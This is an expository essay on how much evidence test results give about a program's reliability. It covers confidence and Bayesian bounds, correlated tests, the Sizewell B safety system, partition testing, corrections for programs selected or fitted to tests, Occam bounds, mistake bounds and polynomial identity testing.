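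Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, explain that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who wants to stop when the results look good needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals, one for each possible number of tests. With probability 1 − δ, all of them contain the true value at once, so the tester can stop at any point. Dividing the 5% between two planned stopping points is a simple way to get similar protection. The tester accepts the program after 3,688 tests without a failure or, if there has been exactly one failure, after about 5,570 tests with no second failure. Each route has at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a program that is over the limit. This adds about 700 tests for a program that never fails.

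A program repaired after a failure is a new program, so the tester has to start counting correct outputs again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad repair can make the program less reliable by any amount, and that a long run without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repaired program from testing.

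### From confidence to belief

A confidence level describes the test procedure, not the program that passed. Even specialists sometimes forget this, as when Christensen and colleagues wrongly infer that if every run passes, the property holds with the stated probability.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 programs. Ten are perfect, and the other 990 fail on slightly more than one input in 1,000. The company runs 2,995 tests on each program. All ten perfect programs pass every test, but so do nearly 5% of the others, or about 50. Only about one in six of the programs that passed is perfect, even though the company tested each one at 95% confidence.

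*Bayesian* statistics takes such starting odds into account. It begins with a probability for each possible value of p, called the prior, and updates it after the tests. An early example is the *rule of succession* of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. It treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at the start. After n correct outputs in a row, the probability that the next one is correct is the average of (1 − p)^(n+1) over all values of p, divided by the average of (1 − p)^n. This comes to

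(n + 1)/(n + 2).

After 2,995 correct outputs, the chance of a failure on the next is therefore 1 in 2,997. With the same prior, the probability that p is at most ε after n clean tests is 1 − (1 − ε)^(n+1), so 2,994 tests, one fewer than the earlier formula requires, are enough for a 95% belief that p is at most 1 in 1,000. The two numbers are so close because a uniform prior is very pessimistic, giving even odds that the program fails on more than half of its inputs.

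Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to development methods. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in all eight of its past projects, the rule gives a 90% chance that it will succeed in the ninth, which is far too low for a nuclear plant. They also show that if a program has run for some period without failing, and the assessor has no other knowledge, the program has a 50:50 chance of running for another period of the same length without failing.

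Laplace's prior gives almost the same odds for the primality program. After a million correct answers, the chance that the next million are all correct is about one half. The chance that the program is right on all 18 quintillion numbers is about one in 18 trillion. On this prior, testing a tiny share of the inputs cannot make claim A, that the program is right on every input, at all likely.

This seems too harsh. Many short programs have no bugs, and somebody may well have written a correct primality test in 2,000 bits. An assessor can allow for this by giving "no bugs" a probability of its own. Suppose they give it 10% and spread the remaining 90% evenly over all values of p, as Laplace did. After 2,995 clean tests, the probability of no bugs rises to 99.7%.

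That is suspiciously good for three seconds of testing. The even spread gives most of the remaining 90% to terrible programs, which the tests quickly rule out. If the assessor instead gives the 90% to programs that fail on one input in a billion, nearly all of those also pass, and the probability of no bugs stays at about 10%. The initial belief in a perfect program and the test results are the same in both cases. The answers differ because the assessor assumed different failure rates for the imperfect programs, and they probably have little evidence about those rates.

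### Conservative Bayesian inference

*Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, deals with this problem by letting the assessor state only the part of a prior they are willing to defend, for example a 50% chance that p is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors fit this statement. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim, so nobody can accuse the assessor of picking a flattering one.

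Suppose the final claim is that p is at most 1 in 1,000. The worst prior is easy to find by hand. It puts the whole 50% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because that makes a good program as unlikely as possible to pass. The other 50% goes just above 1 in 1,000, because those are the bad programs with the best chance of passing. If θ is the initial confidence and g the stricter goal (here 1 in 10,000), the assessor's confidence in the claim after n clean tests is at least

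θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)^n].

The assessor then needs the following number of clean tests to be 95% sure that p is at most 1 in 1,000.

| Initial confidence (θ) | If the assessor's goal is "no bugs at all" | If the goal is "p at most 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,140 | 5,710 |
| 50% | 2,943 | 3,270 |
| 90% | 747 | 830 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about a quarter of the tests that the standard formula requires, and one who starts at 10% needs nearly twice as many. An assessor with no initial confidence can never run enough tests. The method also gives no support to claim A. If the assessor's only statement is a 10% chance of no bugs, the worst prior puts the other 90% on programs that almost never fail, and correct outputs barely lower the probability of those programs.

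Initial confidence can come from knowing how the software was developed. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a safety system meets its target, partly because its developers had to follow a strict international standard. The recipient of the primality program has only a note from a stranger. Perhaps 10% confidence is reasonable for a short program with a simple job, but this is a judgement, and the table shows how many more correct outputs are needed if the recipient chooses a lower figure.

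### Tests that resemble each other

The calculations so far treat each test as independent. Tests can be dependent even if every input is a legitimate sample of real use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of an aircraft that meets one patch of turbulence after another, which can put its control system under growing stress. Inputs that cause failures may also lie close together, so a system that encounters one keeps encountering them for a while. A failure can also corrupt a program's memory and make the next failure more likely.

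Salako and Zhao use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz with one extra number, λ (lambda), the chance that a failure is followed by another. If tests are independent, λ equals p. In this model, a program passes n tests with probability

(1 − p)[1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1).

For a program that fails on 1 input in 1,000, this gives:

| Chance that another failure follows a failure (λ) | Chance of passing 2,995 tests | Tests needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
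|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 5% | 2,995 |
| 0.5 | 22% | about 6,000 |
| 0.9 | 74% | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 99.9% | no number is enough |

The program fails equally often in every row. With a higher λ the failures come in longer bursts, so there are fewer bursts for the tester to encounter. In the last row every test has the same result as the first, so 2,995 tests provide as much evidence as one.

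An assessor rarely knows λ, and Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence can make the final claim extremely optimistic. Their extension of conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state how much they doubt independence, then finds the worst prior consistent with that doubt. Strangely, in some cases a perfect record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures, and past a certain point further success reduces confidence.

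Confidence in a program can fall as it passes more tests. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that a program is good and fails independently on 1 input in 10,000. They see a 9% chance that it is bad and fails independently on 1 in 1,000, and a 1% chance that its results are all alike, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that it fails every test and otherwise passes them all. Clean tests first make the independently failing bad program less likely, and confidence that the program is good rises to about 98% after 4,500 tests. But a good program should fail about five times in 50,000 tests. If there are no failures by then, identical results become the more likely explanation, and confidence that the program is good drops to 38%. A few scattered failures would have been reassuring, because they would have shown that the results were not all alike.

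The tester can avoid most of this with the primality program. The program keeps no state between runs, so if the tester draws each number independently, the results are independent too. Testing a million consecutive numbers would not give the same guarantee. For software that controls a machine, testers usually reset the system between tests and treat a whole episode, such as an emergency shutdown, as one test.

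### One failure in a billion hours

The most commonly quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even this rate would leave about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing for rates like this would take. Suppose a control system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means its average time to failure is ten billion hours. A tester who runs one copy should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the wait is still 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate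 of the rate.

Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as testers removed its first few bugs. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less.

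Prior knowledge could in principle fill the gap, but nearly all the confidence would have to come from it. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an assessor wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand. The assessor essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts. They also considered other evidence, such as a good record with similar products, and concluded that adding it to a long test without failures gives more confidence, but not dramatically more.

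These arguments are sound for the systems they describe, but the obstacle is testing time more than the number of runs. Ray and Thakkar calculate that a tester needs about three billion failure-free runs to support a limit of one failure in a billion. At a millisecond each, those runs would take 35 days on one machine. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that receives inputs rarely and runs quickly in the laboratory. If a system gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at their target rate falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days.

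Even the aircraft target is easier to test if the program has no memory. At ten inputs a second, the target is roughly one failure in 360 trillion inputs, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about a quadrillion (10^15) runs without a failure. A million processors could do this in under two weeks if each run took a millisecond. But the outputs of most control programs depend on what happened earlier in the flight. The oracle would also have to check outputs as fast as the processors produced them, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

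The choice of test inputs also limits the failure rate that testing can support, however fast the computer. Suppose one real input in a million is of a kind that the tester's random generator never produces. The program might fail on all of those inputs, so no amount of testing with that generator can support a failure rate below one in a million. To support one in a billion, the tester's model of real use has to be accurate to about one part in a billion, and hardly anyone knows that precisely how their software will be used.

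### The reactor at Sizewell

Engineers have used this kind of testing for critical software, but with a far less demanding target. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, the primary protection system runs on computers and shuts down the reactor in an emergency. While it was still being planned, a minister told Parliament, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, that a secondary protection system would not be based on computers. He added that the nuclear inspectors would not let the operator use the primary system's software without an acceptable safety case.

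The target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a situation in which the system has to act. Engineers tested the final version on 5,000 simulated demands to support this claim at 99% confidence. By the formula, that confidence requires 4,603 tests without a failure, and 5,000 without a failure would give 99.3%.

A limit of one failure in 1,000 demands may be acceptable for a reactor because demands are rare and the software was not the only protection. With one demand a year, a system at the limit would fail about once in 1,000 years. Rare demands also make it more plausible that the results are independent, since the plant returns to normal in between. British nuclear regulators have treated one failure in 10,000 demands as the lowest failure rate that anyone can justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system.

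A later project, the UK EPR reactor design, considered testing up to that level. EDF and Areva proposed 5,000 tests on the real equipment and raised the possibility of 50,000 on a simulator, according to *GDA Issue GI-UKEPR-CI-02* from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Showing with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes 46,050 tests without a failure, so 50,000 such tests would be enough. But the simulator results would apply to the real equipment only if the two behave in the same way.

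### The same program under different inputs

Suppose the 2,000 bits contain only a special case for the number 2 and the shortcut described earlier, which looks at the remainder when 2^(n−1) is divided by n. Mathematicians call this shortcut the *Fermat test* to base 2. By the accepted count, about 119 million composites below 2^64 pass it as if they were prime, the smallest being 341, so the note that came with the program is false.

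A tester who draws numbers uniformly at random from the 64-bit range will almost certainly never find a failure. There are 119 million failures among 18 quintillion numbers, so p is about one in 155 billion. At a millisecond per run, finding one would take nearly five years on average. A tester who counts up from 1 would reach the first failure, 341, in about a third of a second.

Which tester has the better method depends on what the program is for. If the user will feed it random 64-bit numbers, the random tester is right to accept it, since it will fail only about once in 155 billion runs. But it will fail much more often if the user mostly enters small numbers. It gets three of the first thousand wrong (341, 561 and 645), so for numbers drawn evenly from that range the failure rate is 0.3%, nearly half a billion times higher. If an opponent chooses the numbers, the program could fail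 every time.

Both testers ran the same code with a perfect oracle. They differed only in their choice of inputs, and the formula gives no way to tell which choice is right.

### When it helps to divide the inputs into classes

Many testers distrust random sampling and instead divide the inputs into classes, such as small primes, large primes, even numbers and squares, and try a few from each. This is called *partition testing*, and it seems obviously better than choosing inputs at random.

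Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, compared random testing with partition testing and found surprisingly little difference. Random testing finds at least one failure in n tests with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For partition testing, the probability is one minus the product of (1 − p_i)^(n_i) over the classes, where p_i is the failure probability within class i and n_i is the number of tests from it. Hamlet and Taylor extended an earlier model by Duran and Ntafos, varying the number of classes and how failures were spread among them. Random testing was at least 80% as effective in every version of that model. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as one test from each of 25 classes, and random tests usually take less work because nobody has to devise the classes.

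Partition testing would be perfect if every input in a class behaved the same way, since one test would settle the whole class, but a tester who knew that would already know nearly everything about the program. In practice classes contain both successes and failures, and Hamlet and Taylor found that making them more uniform changed little. Partition testing improved when there were a few classes that random inputs seldom reach and that have a very high failure rate. It clearly did better than random testing when at least 1% of these classes failed on every input, and worse when only 0.1% did. Dividing the inputs helps if the tester has a good idea of where the failures are.

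Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend what they call *suspicion testing*, testing hardest where trouble seems likely. Their examples include code written by the least experienced programmer and code that changed late in the project. Someone who receives an opaque program doesn't have this history, but they may know how programs for the same job tend to fail.

This knowledge can greatly reduce the testing needed to find a fault in the primality program. Some products of two primes have a second prime that is one less than twice the first, such as 37 × 73 = 2,701. The Fermat test to base 2 misclassifies such a product as prime whenever the first prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, which happens in about half of cases. A tester who suspects that the program uses this shortcut and tries ten of these products at random has a 99.9% chance of exposing it, while a tester who draws numbers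 uniformly at random would need 155 billion runs on average. The first tester has to guess a mistake the code might contain but doesn't have to understand the code.

However, passing such tests does not establish a failure rate. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish between looking for failures, which requires unusual inputs, and gaining confidence in everyday use, which requires typical ones. They calculate that passing one test in each of 100 classes supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 25, even if the classes are as good as a random sample. To be 99% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 4.6 million passing tests drawn from the operational distribution, no matter how well the classes were chosen. It makes sense to run the suspicious inputs first, since they are few and may reveal a failure within seconds, and to start counting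 passes only when the random tests begin.

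## Correcting for how the program was found

A run of 4,603 clean tests supports a limit of one failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence, provided that the program was chosen before the tests were drawn. Suppose a company generates a million programs, each of which fails on one input in 500, and runs them all on the same 4,603 tests. On average, about 100 of them will pass every test by luck. If the company discards the rest and sells one of these, the buyer gets a program with a perfect test record that fails at twice the supposed limit.

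Yudkowsky (2007), in *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, illustrates the problem with a lottery of about 131 million possible combinations. In his example, a box always beeps for the winning combination but also beeps for one losing combination in four. Ten such boxes all beep for only about one losing combination in a million, but in a lottery this large that is still more than 100 losing combinations. Someone who tries combinations until all ten boxes beep has therefore probably found a loser. A larger lottery would require more boxes.

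Training and repair are searches too. Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs on the training examples are right, and a programmer fixing a bug changes the code until the failed test passes. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once programmers have fixed the faults a set of tests exposed, there is no reason to think those tests have any further significance. In *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, Hamlet (1985) imagines the programmer as an opponent who knows the tests in advance. Such a programmer could make the program pass them all and still leave it wrong.

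### The union bound

The correction relies on the *union bound*, the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is never more than the sum of their separate chances. This holds even if the events are related, which is useful here because different programs often fail on the same inputs.

Call a candidate program bad if its failure probability exceeds ε. A bad candidate passes n random tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). With k candidates, the chance that any bad one passes is therefore at most k × e^(−εn). To keep this at or below δ, the tester needs

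n ≥ (ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With this many tests, it doesn't matter how somebody chose among the candidates that passed. If there is only one candidate, ln k is zero and the formula is the same as before.

When somebody has trained or rewritten a program to fit the tests, it is hard to say how many candidates they considered. The safe approach is to count every program the search could have returned. There are 2^ℓ different strings of ℓ bits, so ln k is ℓ ln 2 and the tester needs

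n ≥ (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

The table shows the number of clean tests for ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01.

| How somebody found the program | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| They fixed it before drawing the tests | about 4,600 |
| They picked the best of 1,000 candidates | about 11,500 |
| They picked the best of a million candidates | about 18,400 |
| They fitted a 200-bit program to the tests | about 143,000 |
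| They fitted a 2,000-bit program to the tests | about 1.39 million |
| They fitted a model of 1.6 trillion bits to the tests | about 1.1 quadrillion |

Choosing among candidates requires relatively few extra tests, since even a million candidates only quadruple the number needed. Fitting requires many more because every extra bit of program length doubles the number of possible programs. Evidence can also be measured in bits. *Einstein's Arrogance* (Read the Sequences) gives the rule that picking out one of 100 million hypotheses takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2^27 is slightly more than 100 million. By the same rule, picking out one of 2^2,000 programs takes 2,000 bits. A clean test provides only about 0.00144 bits of evidence against a program that fails on one input in 1,000, so reaching 2,000 bits takes nearly 1.39 million clean tests.

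The recipient of the primality program can use this correction to judge other people's test records. Suppose the stranger's note came with a log of 100,000 random numbers, all classified correctly. Somebody may have searched for a program that fits the log, in which case the log supports a failure-rate limit of only about one in 72. The recipient can get a much lower limit by drawing 4,603 random numbers after the program arrives, if the program classifies them all correctly.

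### Large models and fresh tests

If a model with 100 billion weights (1.6 trillion bits) got a billion training examples right, the formula's upper limit on its failure probability would be about 1,100, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

This doesn't show that large models are unreliable. The formula has to cover even the worst program the search could have returned, such as one that stores the training examples in a table and guesses on everything else. According to *Occam's Razor*, a chapter from a learning theory textbook, such a table takes n + 1 bits per example for n-bit inputs. That is 65 bits for 64-bit numbers, so a 2,000-bit program has room for only about 30 examples and can't have memorised a million. A model of 1.6 trillion bits has room for nearly 25 billion examples.

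Testing on fresh inputs removes the penalty. Once the weights are final, the tester can draw new inputs that had no influence on the search. Only one candidate is then being tested, so 4,603 tests without an error support the same limit for the huge model as for the 2,000-bit program.

The tests stop being fresh as soon as their results influence the next version. Suppose a developer may submit up to ten versions to the same hidden tests and stops when one passes. If the tester reports only "passed" or "failed", each new version can depend only on all the earlier ones having failed, so there are only ten possible versions and 6,908 tests are enough. If the tester also reports how many tests each version failed, the developer can react differently to each score, so the number of possible versions multiplies with each round. Counting all of them in the union bound raises the requirement to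 about 109,000 tests. A tester who reveals which inputs failed should assume that the developer fitted the program to the tests.

Drawing new tests for every version solves only part of the problem. A bad version has up to a 1% chance of passing, so a developer who submits 100 of them has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. To prevent this, the tester has to divide δ by the number of versions, k, which adds the same ln k to the formula. With a public benchmark, nobody knows k, because many developers run many versions on the same tasks and publish the ones that score well.

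### Whether short programs deserve more trust

The formula seems to justify Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, because we need fewer correct answers to trust a short program than a long one. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) credits the result behind this argument to Blumer and colleagues (1987).

It takes m bits to write down m arbitrary yes/no answers, so a much shorter program that reproduces all of them must use some pattern in them. An *Occam algorithm* is a learning procedure that always finds such a program. The chapter *Occam's Razor* proves that an efficient Occam algorithm, given enough random examples, returns a program that fails on at most a fraction ε of new inputs, with confidence 1 − δ. This holds for any distribution of inputs, as long as the examples and the new inputs come from the same one.

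The program may get longer as the number of examples m grows, as long as its length grows no faster than m^β for some β below 1. If the length is exactly m^β bits and we ignore the small term for δ, the formula requires

m ≥ (ln 2/ε)^(1/(1−β)).

For a limit of one failure in 1,000, this is about 480,000 examples if β is 0.5 and more than 10^28 if β is 0.9. If a program is nearly as long as the data, the fact that it fits the data is almost no evidence that it is right. In 1990, Board and Pitt proved a partial converse for classes of rules in which adding a list of exceptions to a rule gives another rule in the class. If such a class can be learned efficiently from random examples, an Occam algorithm can learn it.

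The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the theorem but not the conclusion people draw from it. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), he argues that the bound comes from having few candidates, and short programs benefit only because there aren't many of them. A small set of very long programs would do just as well. In his example, someone numbers all possible rules and considers only those numbered m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples n. Most of these rules are enormous. For m = 11, the rule's number alone has nearly 300 billion digits. But there are only about n/ln n such rules, so the probability that any with an error rate of q or more gets every example right is at most about n(1 − q)^n/ln n. With 12,000 examples and an error rate of one in 1,000, this is less than 1%.

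A list of 1,000 rules picked at random would give a similar guarantee, provided that somebody wrote it down before seeing the data, even if none of the rules had a description as short as "rule number 11^(11^11)". *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (Herrmann, 2020) proves a very similar theorem that would favour complex hypotheses. Critics have called Herrmann's "Anti-Occam" algorithms ill-defined. Shalizi thinks this is unfair, because ordinary Occam algorithms also depend on how people choose to write the rules down. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg has since combined arguments from both sides into a qualified defence of the razor.

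Shalizi seems right about why the theorem works, but program length has a practical advantage because the recipient can measure it. They can count 2,000 bits without trusting anyone, whereas a short list of very complicated rules helps them only if they know that whoever found the program kept to the list. They do need to check what runs the program, since a stranger who designed the interpreter could have hidden a large table of answers in it. An ordinary processor that existed before the program leaves little room for this.

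Shortness is also evidence only of a low failure rate (claim B), not of correctness on every input (claim A). Shalizi notes that a model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one. A search for the shortest program that passes a few million random tests within the time limit would probably find the flawed Fermat test from the previous section, or something like it, before any correct program.

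### Predicting a stream of outputs

Sometimes the observer can't choose inputs and only sees outputs in a fixed order, such as a program's answers for 1, 2, 3 and so on. Later outputs don't come from the same distribution as earlier ones, so the formulas above don't apply. But a different guarantee is available if the observer knows that the program is at most ℓ bits long and respects the runtime bound.

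The observer lists all programs that meet these two conditions. Before each output, they run every program on the list and predict the most common answer. When the real output appears, they cross off every program that gave a different answer. If the prediction was wrong, at most half of the programs gave the right answer, so the list shrinks by at least half. The list starts with fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) programs and never becomes empty, because the program that generates the stream stays on it. The observer therefore makes at most ℓ mistakes, however long the stream is.

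This method is called the *halving algorithm*. Littlestone used it in 1988 to prove mistake bounds, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024). If the 2,000-bit program classified every 64-bit number in order, the vote would mispredict at most 2,000 of its 18 quintillion outputs.

This guarantee applies to the vote, not to any single program on the list. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) compares voting with following an arbitrary program that has been right so far, which is what someone does when they rely on an opaque program because of its good record. Each mistake may then eliminate only the program being followed, so the observer could be wrong almost as many times as there are programs.

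Nobody can hold the vote in practice either. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that the halving algorithm has to go through the whole list of candidates. For 2,000 bits, that list has about 10^602 entries. Efficient versions exist for special cases. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) describes one that predicts highly repetitive sequences by taking votes among blocks that have already appeared in the sequence.

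### When the mistakes can come

The mistake bound limits how many mistakes the vote makes, but not when it makes them. All 2,000 could come in the first minute, or one could come after a quadrillion correct predictions. *Formal Learning Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) discusses a similar situation using Nelson Goodman's example of "grue" emeralds, which are green if examined before a certain time and blue otherwise. An observer who assumes that all emeralds are green, and changes theory only when a blue one turns up, will eventually settle on the right theory, if one of these theories is right. But they may never know that they have, since any number of green emeralds is compatible with a later switch to blue.

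A late switch takes very little code. A programmer can add the instruction "if n exceeds 2^1000, give the opposite answer" to any short program. This might add 100 bits and hardly any running time, since the program only has to check how long n is. An observer who had seen a billion outputs every second since the Big Bang would have seen about 4 × 10^26 of them, while 2^1000 is about 10^301. To rule out such a switch from the initial outputs alone, the observer would have to keep watching until every pair of programs on the list that ever disagree had already done so, and no practical number of outputs is enough for that.

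The runtime bound makes the vote possible in principle, because the observer knows how long to wait for each program before crossing it off. Without it, a single program that never answers could delay the vote forever. Marcus Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* considers prediction with all programs and no runtime bound. Each mistake in predicting a sequence still at least halves the total weight of the remaining programs, so the number of mistakes is still limited, but nobody can compute the predictions exactly.

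However, the runtime bound does not limit how late a switch can come. If the bound allows more steps for larger inputs, a program can use them to run a second, tiny program further as inputs grow, and change its answers once the tiny program finishes. Some tiny programs run for an extraordinarily long time before finishing, and no general method can calculate an upper limit on that time from the program's length.

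The primality program doesn't accept numbers beyond 2^64, so it can't have a switch there. It could have one at 2^63. Testing numbers in order from 1, at a millisecond each, would take 292 million years to reach that switch, but testing random numbers would expose it almost immediately because it would affect half of all inputs.

### Mathematical patterns that fail late

Late failures also occur where nobody planted them. In 1919, the mathematician George Pólya counted the whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number, including repeated factors (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). The even group was never ahead at any point from 2 up to about 1,500, and the claim that it never would be became known as Pólya's conjecture.

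Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff describe the later checks in *Sign Changes in Sums of the Liouville Function*. Gupta checked up to 20,000 in 1940 and Lehmer eventually checked up to 600,000, and neither found an exception. In 1958, Haselgrove proved that the even group must take the lead somewhere, without showing where. Lehman found a counterexample two years later, and in 1980 Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257. A program that always answers "no" when asked whether the even group is ahead is about as short and fast as a program can be, and starting from 2, it is right more than 906 million times in a row.

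Pál Turán studied a related sum, which adds 1/k for each k in the even group and subtracts 1/k for each k in the odd group. Borwein and colleagues found that the sum first becomes negative at k = 72,185,376,951,205, using about two and a half years of processor time. An observer who saw one output per millisecond would have waited nearly 2,300 years to see this.

Mertens' conjecture, from 1897, is a more extreme case. It concerns whole numbers with no repeated prime factor, and claims that for every x above 1, the count of such numbers up to x with an even number of prime factors differs from the count with an odd number by less than √x. Odlyzko and te Riele disproved it in 1985, but nobody has found a specific counterexample. The limit holds for every value computed so far, up to 10^16, according to *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025), which describes trying to find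 the first exception precisely as futile at present. *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture* (Kim and Nguyen, 2025) shows that the first exception is below about e^(1.96 × 10^19), a number with more than eight quintillion digits.

These examples were also selected. Mathematicians like to retell cases where a conjecture failed late, so the examples don't show how often late failures happen. They do show that a long run of successes can be weak evidence compared with theory. In 1942, Ingham showed that Pólya's conjecture would imply infinitely many exact relations between certain numbers connected with the distribution of primes. If such relations seem unlikely, that is a reason to doubt the conjecture, and checking small cases could not have revealed it.

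### Hamlet's "probable correctness"

Hamlet wanted test results to be evidence that a program is correct, not just that it rarely fails. He disliked the standard formula because it ignores the size of the program and needs an operational distribution, which is often unknown. By that formula, 45 tests without a failure give 90% confidence that a program fails at most 5% of the time, and he thought 45 tests were far too few.

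Hamlet's theory of *probable correctness*, which he set out in 1985 and published in a journal in 1987, treats every possible run of a program as an object in a large pool, marked as a success or a failure. The tester draws runs at random. Hamlet argued that as successes accumulate, it becomes more likely that the pool contains no failures. He adapted the calculation from Leslie Valiant's work on machine learning. He saw no need for an operational distribution because he was asking whether any failures exist, not how often users encounter them.

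To account for program size, Hamlet divided the code into "fault units" of perhaps 20 statements each. A program with 10,000 statements then has 500 units. If the units fail independently, a 99% chance that none of them fails requires each unit's failure probability to be at most about one in 50,000. By the standard formula, supporting that limit at 99% confidence takes about 230,000 tests without a failure.

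But testers can only choose inputs, and inputs reach some parts of the code far more often than others. Hamlet compared this to drawing balls from an urn with a magnet. Even if every ball drawn is silver, the urn may still hold brass balls, because the magnet picks up only steel. Hamlet and Taylor later corrected errors in the calculation and asked how anyone could draw independent samples of a program's possible runs. They also found that the division into classes is arbitrary yet changes the result, and concluded that the theory requires too many tests ever to be practical.

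A more basic problem is that a series of successes only limits the share of failures in the pool. In the simplest case, the corrected calculation gives the same probability of missing every failure, (1 − p)^n, as the standard formula. A program like the Fermat test can therefore pass millions of random tests without being correct. To conclude that there are probably no failures, and not just that they are rare, the tester needs an initial probability that the program is correct, which Hamlet's theory does not provide.

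## What the source code and the runtime bound add

The calculations so far use the code only to set the penalty for program length. A tester who could only send numbers to the program and read its answers would need the same 4,603 clean runs to support a limit of one failure in 1,000. The code and a runtime bound can reduce that number, occasionally to one, because software tools can extract useful facts from code that nobody understands.

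### Testing every input

Because of the runtime bound, a tester can run the program on every possible input and be certain of finishing. There are 2^32 32-bit inputs, about 4.3 billion, and testing them all at a million a second takes about 72 minutes. If every output is right, the tester has established claim A, correctness on every input, with no confidence level and no need to know the operational distribution. But each extra bit doubles the work, so testing all 2^64 64-bit inputs would take about 585 years even at a billion a second.

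The recipient of the primality program could test it on every number below 2^32. At a millisecond per number, this would take 50 days on one processor, or about an hour on 1,200. A sieve, which crosses out the multiples of each prime in turn, can serve as the oracle because it lists every prime in this range within minutes. The test would be worth running for a user who mostly enters small numbers, but it covers only one in 4.3 billion of the numbers that the program accepts as input.

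Sometimes the code shows that many inputs are equivalent. ARC gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits whose output depends only on the first ten. Nobody could test all 2^100 inputs, but 1,024 runs cover every case. A tool can often discover such a dependence by tracing which input bits reach the output. A very short runtime bound has a similar effect. If a program reads its input from left to right, one bit per step, and always stops within 20 steps, it never reads past the 20th bit, so about two million runs cover inputs of every length. The primality program's bound of a million steps is far too large to make exhaustive testing feasible this way.

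### When one test is enough

A program whose code contains only additions and multiplications must compute a polynomial, such as x² + 3x + 1. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few inputs. If the program computes x² + 3x + 1 when it should compute x² + 2x + 1, its output is off by x, so every input except zero exposes the mistake.

In general, a polynomial of degree d (the highest power in it) is zero for at most d values of x, unless it is zero everywhere. Suppose the tester draws one input at random from a *field*, a number system that allows division by anything except zero, such as the remainders after division by a prime. If the field has q elements, and neither the program nor the correct polynomial has a degree above d, a wrong program gives the right output with probability at most

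d/q.

The same limit holds for polynomials in several variables. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published a version of it in 1978 in work on program testing, and Richard Zippel and Jack Schwartz independently found versions at about the same time. Using it to compare two polynomials is called *polynomial identity testing*.

The tester can get d from the code by counting multiplications. The input x has degree 1, an addition never raises the highest degree so far, and a multiplication at most doubles it. A program that performs 40 multiplications therefore has degree at most 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. A runtime bound of 40 steps would give the same limit without counting. If the field has 2^61 − 1 elements, a wrong program gets a random input right with probability at most 2^40/(2^61 − 1), or about 5 in 10 million. A second random input reduces this to about 2 in 10 trillion.

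By the standard sampling formula, one correct output supports only the claim, at 95% confidence, that the program fails on at most 95% of inputs. Here one correct output supports claim A, because a program of this kind, if it is wrong at all, is wrong on almost every input. About the code, the tester had to know only that it does nothing except add and multiply, and how many multiplications it performs, not why it works or what its constants are for. The tester also needed a trusted way to compute the correct polynomial at one point, which may be much slower than the program.

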